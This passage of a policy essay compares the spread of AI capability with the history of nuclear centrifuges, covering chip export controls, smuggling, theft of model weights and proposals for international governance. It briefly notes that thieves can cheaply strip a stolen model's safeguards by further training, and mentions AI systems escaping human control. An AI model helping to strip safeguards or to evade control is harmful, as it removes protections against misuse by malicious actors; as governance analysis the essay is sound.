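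If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 3,000 of them draw about 4 megawatts and 160,000 draw over 220 megawatts. Many existing data centres could supply a developer with 4 megawatts, but 220 megawatts is as much as a small power station produces.

The United States has tried to control the spread of AI capability mainly by restricting chip exports. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and a year later it tightened the rules to cover weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It relaxed the rules in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing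 such sales case by case.

Smuggling has weakened the controls by an uncertain amount. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 H100s would be enough for three simultaneous training runs the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's, but 140,000 would be too few for one run like Grok 4's. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving chips worth at least $160 million.

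Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier despite the controls. The controls may be one reason they remain behind, since Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and nobody knows how long the lag would be without the controls. Chip limits also affect how many people a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, which benchmark scores don't measure directly.

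Groups with skilled staff can get much more out of a freely downloadable model than groups without them. In the summer of 2026 the security company Tenzai used open-weight models from Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in real organisations' networks, according to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*. The result reflects the skill of Tenzai's staff in building a system around the models, as well as Z.ai's work. AISI likewise expects that better supporting software or a human guiding the model would improve on its Zero Energy results.

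Closed developers also have to keep their weights from being stolen. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways an attacker might get at them and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Strong security is hard to reconcile with letting hundreds of researchers work with a model and millions of customers use it. Trusted customers are also a risk. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model.

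How much the theft of a model's weights would speed up the spread depends on how soon the thief could get a similar model without it. A rival that could build or distil one within six months would gain about six months, plus whatever it learned from studying the weights. A group that cannot train models would gain about as much, as long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models, because it could otherwise wait for one.

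## What the centrifuge record can and cannot say about AI

Pakistan's engineers needed more than two years to turn copied drawings into enriched uranium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has a finished model and needs only the chips and software to run it. Much of Pakistan's delay therefore has no equivalent in AI, though some of it does.

### Five steps, side by side

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens AI chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and training to enrichment. Training and enrichment are both slow and expensive, and people can use the output of either for good or harm. The paper acknowledges that the match is inexact, since chips process data rather than uranium and a capable model has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

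| Step | Centrifuges | Closest AI match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the design | Drawings and manuals | Published training methods | Weights are a finished model, so a thief needs no design |
| Obtaining the equipment | Rotors, bearings, UF6 | AI chips | Chips arrive in working order |
| Making it work | Years of crashed rotors | Failed training runs | Anyone with the weights skips this step |
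| Scaling up | Thousands of machines in cascades | Thousands of chips in a data centre | The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Being detected | Large orders, traces of uranium | Large chip orders, heavy power use | Copying a file moves nothing that a customs officer could find |

Khan's blueprints showed how to build centrifuges, which could enrich uranium for a bomb. A model's weights are the product of training, so their closest nuclear equivalent would be a stock of enriched uranium that anyone could duplicate for free. The comparison is imperfect because a model needs chips every time someone uses it, while enriched uranium needs no further centrifuges.

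Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Citing Kemp among others, they note that information about weapon design has often not been enough to build a bomb. With public weights, a person with moderate expertise can use a model without paying to train it. Khan's drawings are more like published training methods, which show a competent team what to try but leave it a good deal to work out.

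Buying chips is also a much easier way to gain a capability than buying centrifuge parts. Iran had parts for 500 P-1s but for years could not build one that ran reliably, whereas a smuggled chip normally works as well as a legal one. The centrifuge record is a better guide to making chips than to using them, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips has to master a very difficult manufacturing process. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one supplier, ASML. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. Chip controls therefore have fewer suppliers to cover, at least until Chinese companies catch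 up, which Horowitz and Kahn think they may do in time.

Teams that train large models learn from failed runs, much as centrifuge builders learn from crashed rotors. Someone who has the weights does not need that experience, but may face a similar difficulty when trying to act on the model's answers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, note that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. Libya's failure with its twenty complete centrifuges is therefore somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, but much less so about hacking, where a model can carry out many of the steps itself.

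Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 SWU today, as it did in 1976, although better centrifuges do the work with fewer machines. In AI, better methods reduce the work itself. At the lower of the published estimates, the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and many more soon afterwards as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Of his eight, only China had tested a weapon by then, though Israel had probably built some. At a threefold fall each year, the computation needed to train an AI model drops by the same factor of two to five in 8 to 18 months.

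Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that a large movement of centrifuges, reactors or scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect at a port than uranium because they are not radioactive.

But a leading data centre should be far easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Training a model like Grok 4 in three months would take over 220 megawatts, while a centrifuge plant that fuels a large reactor uses 0.8 megawatts. In this respect frontier training resembles gaseous diffusion, which took too much space and power for a secret programme. Running a finished model should be harder to detect because it needs far less power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, an eight-chip server draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric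 car uses.

### Why 19 years and four months do not divide

Iran took 19 years from its first drawings to its first production-type cascade. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. The ratio of these two figures, 57, does not measure how much faster AI spreads than centrifuges.

Iran's interval runs from the purchase of leaked designs to a working cascade, and includes years of thin staffing, tightening export controls and a suspension that Iran's diplomats agreed to. The four-month interval for AI runs from when one company's model reaches a given score to when another company publishes a model that is about as good. The second company has usually trained its own model, started before the first had finished, and wants people to download the result. Nobody has leaked anything, and no government stopped these companies from publishing, though American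 chip controls may have slowed some of them.

The two figures also differ in whose progress they measure. The AI lag ends when the fastest of many developers catches up, so it contains no information about the slower ones. The other figure is for Iran alone, which was slow. A comparison using the fastest recipient of Khan's designs would start from Pakistan's 2.3 years to first enrichment.

A fairer comparison would use capable teams that had the equipment and knew the thing could be done. The fifteen people at Oak Ridge in 1960 had a test cascade running within 15 months, and DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so the ratio is a little under four. This is a rough comparison, since the Oak Ridge team started with Zippe's design and DeepSeek with its own language models, and R1 did not fully catch up. Still, choosing different cases has reduced the ratio from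 57 to less than four.

### Stolen weights and scarce chips

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a leading model and already has a suitable server. A file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.4 terabytes, takes about 31 hours to copy over a 100-megabit connection. The group also needs software to run the model. Moonshot published this software with Kimi K3, but a group that stole only the weights of a closed model would have to write or adapt its own, which might take a skilled team days or weeks. Once the group removes the model's safeguards by further training, which Klyman and Piliero note is easy and cheap, it can use all of the model's capabilities.

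Pakistan in 1976 was much further from a working capability, with flawed drawings of a centrifuge and two years of prototype work ahead. Libya was a little closer because it received complete centrifuges, but it never enriched uranium with them. No recipient in the centrifuge record got a working capability within weeks of a theft. Like Libya, though, those who steal an AI model may have nobody who could build the next version.

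Now suppose a government has good engineers and all the published research, but only 3,000 H100 chips. This is much more like Pakistan in 1976, which had designs, capable physicists and an impatient prime minister but lacked equipment. Like Pakistan, the government would probably buy through foreign traders and try to order equipment before it was added to the control lists. Its orders would probably attract the attention of foreign intelligence as they grew.

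The government's 3,000 chips could train a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro in three months. A run like Grok 4's, which needs about 160,000 chips for three months, would take those 3,000 chips more than 13 years, so the government would do better to wait for methods that need less computation. If the computation needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold each year, the government would have to wait about 3.6 years before its chips could do it in three months. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the highest published rate, the wait would be about one year.

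Waiting would not have helped Pakistan, because the separative work needed for a bomb would not have fallen and nobody was going to give away weapons-grade uranium. A government short of chips today can wait some months and download an open-weight model about as capable as the current leading models, provided that developers keep publishing open weights. Chip controls would still limit how many copies it could run and whether it could train a leading model of its own, but they would do little to keep it from a capability that is already public.

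### The case for limits on chips and weights

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them, "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), includes a plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Helen Toner argues against this plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she summarises its three measures: governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and technical safeguards would make those models less likely to help with an attack.

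The best argument for this plan is the size of the harm. If a single attack with a new pathogen could kill millions of people, a government has to prevent the first one rather than learn from it. The nuclear precedent is also better than its critics often admit. Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and think that political and technical controls are partly responsible. They want AI controls in place before dangerous model weights become widely available. Khan's career supports acting early, since exporting countries kept adding goods to their control lists after Pakistan had already bought them.

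Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a way to stop any training run, anywhere in the world, that uses more than a set amount of computation. Their methods include limits built into the chips, a registry to track the chips, and licences. They concede that better training methods would soon make any fixed computation limit obsolete, so they want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly.

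Each revision would bring smaller computers under control. Sastry and colleagues would regulate only specialised AI chips, to avoid policing everyone's computer, and accept that unregulated hardware will eventually support risky abilities.

The centrifuge record supports limits on quantity more strongly than limits on access, because large orders attracted attention and small ones mostly got through. By the same reasoning, governments have a fair chance of noticing a cluster of 100,000 chips but very little chance of noticing a cluster of eight.

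### Using the delay to prepare

Toner accepts the danger but thinks permanent denial is the wrong goal. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, the most advanced systems at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip controls can serve a frontier policy because leading models need ever larger clusters, but they are a poor way to contain a fixed capability because its cost keeps falling.

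She illustrates this with an imaginary world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors at first have to watch only the enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use the time to build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid and water system operators improve their security. She supports better forecasts, so that these preparations can start sooner, and limited controls that lengthen the buffer.

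In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits also block useful applications. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe an encouraging precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years been better than people at parts of the work of finding software flaws. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

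The weak point in this approach is the length of the buffer, which was only about four months for The Last Ones. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short and that someone may find a way to make existing public models much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

### Files that will leak anyway

The security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that protecting the weights of leading models will not work in practice. His first example is AT&T's attempt to restrict the source code of its Unix operating system between about 1975 and 1995, which he witnessed from 1985 onwards. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T licensed it to them under severe conditions, but programmers largely ignored the conditions and copied and hoarded the code. He sees the same pattern in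 attempts to restrict encryption software and to stop people copying music and films.

The strongest part of this argument is that one leak is enough to lose control of a secret file. Nobody could recall the files that Khan's associates kept, or Llama's weights after they leaked in 2023.

But Muffett's main example is less one-sided than he suggests. By his own dates, AT&T's restrictions lasted about twenty years, and they stopped mattering when Linux, a free replacement written independently, became good enough. Most open-weight models have also caught up through independent development. AT&T had to give its code to many universities, while an AI developer can sell access and keep the weights on a small number of machines. A determined state could still steal the weights, but a developer needs to protect them for only about six months.

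Encryption is a better example for Muffett's side, because the American government had legal powers that AT&T lacked. The government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, court rulings and executive decisions later reversed most of the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so in hindsight the controls had been restricting something very useful.

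### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Horowitz and Kahn object to comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argue that AI has far more uses and that none of its inputs is as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. They add that a country's first bomb changes its position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy from the bodies that already set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications, and that could do the same for AI.

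Klyman and Piliero think a hard line separates civil from military uses of nuclear technology, but not of AI. A model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They are right about AI, but the nuclear line is much less firm for centrifuges. A plant designed to make reactor fuel could begin making weapons-grade uranium within days, which makes the centrifuge one of the better nuclear comparisons for AI. One difference is that an inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, while nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is.

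Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still a useful lesson if the comparison makes clear why. This seems right, and it is a good reason to compare the technologies step by step before borrowing any nuclear institution for AI.

These critics agree more than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain a limited amount of time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept short delays that help defenders prepare. They disagree with the advocates of strict limits about how long a delay governments can get and what its drawbacks would be. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between leading models and what the public can use at a few months at most. They warn that enforcing a longer gap would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access.

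### Evidence that would settle it

General benchmarks are of limited help here. Evaluators would have to measure the lag in particular dangerous skills over several years and see whether it changed when the rules did. The American decision to allow sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers gives them a chance to do this. If Chinese models close the gap soon after the chips arrive, the controls were probably holding them back, although other things will have changed too.

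The minimum computation needed to reproduce a given dangerous capability matters more in the long run. If it levels off at an amount that only large companies and governments can afford, limits on chips could work for decades. If it keeps falling until a gaming computer is enough, Toner is right that nobody can contain a fixed capability for long.

Her own proposal can be tested in a similar way. When an open-weight model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw, someone could check what share of the flaws of that kind already found by closed models are still unrepaired. If most are, four months is too short and the case for stricter limits is stronger.

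Muffett's view would be stronger if model weights were stolen repeatedly, and weaker if developers regularly kept them secret until open models caught up. If attacks do not increase after a capability becomes freely available, attackers probably lack something else, such as materials or practical skill.

### Sharing the benefits while the lead lasts

Nuclear powers also offered something in return for restraint. The United States pursues civil nuclear arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which, by Klyman and Piliero's account, the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. Hatz describes two proposals for AI that include a similar exchange:

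- "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would have its members regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from countries that stay out.
- "NPT+", named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a way of sharing the benefits.

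Paid or free access to a model is the closest parallel to reactor fuel. A country's hospitals and laboratories could use a leading model on the provider's servers, while the provider kept the weights and blocked dangerous requests. The provider would have to judge requests one by one, because the same model can give both useful and dangerous answers.

An arrangement like this can withhold a dangerous skill only during the lag before a model outside it gains the same skill. Members also have a reason to stay only while the provider's model is better than those they can download, which depends on whether the most advanced models keep improving.

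Suppose, using invented numbers, that in January the leading model scores 100 and gains a dangerous skill. The best open-weight model scores 94 and improves by one point a month, so it is six months behind. By July the open model also scores 100 and has the skill. If the leading model has kept improving at the same rate, it now scores 106, and members still gain six points by staying in the arrangement. If the leading model has stayed at 100, members can download an equally good model and have little reason to keep their promises.

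The time needed to set up the arrangement also matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that governments start negotiating when the skill appears and take four months to agree. With a six-month lag, they withhold the skill for two months. If controls on chips and weights doubled the lag to twelve months, they would withhold it for eight, four times as long. Governments that had agreed the terms beforehand would get the full six months without any new controls. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suspects that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI. In this example, a treaty that took seven months would miss the six-month lag entirely.

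If only the leading companies paused development, others would catch up and the offer would lose its value within months. If everyone paused, the gap would stay open for as long as the pause held. The offer also keeps its value if the leading companies keep advancing, but those advances also produce new dangerous skills, and the provider can withhold each one for only about as long as the previous one.

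An offer of access could also meet political resistance. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country with AI ambitions of its own might see an offer of access the same way.

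Even a country without such ambitions might worry about depending on a foreign provider, as some have with reactor fuel. Protecting against a cut-off costs much less with AI, because the country does not need an enrichment plant. A government that joined a sharing arrangement could use the provider's best model and keep a slightly older open-weight one on its own servers in case the provider withdrew access.
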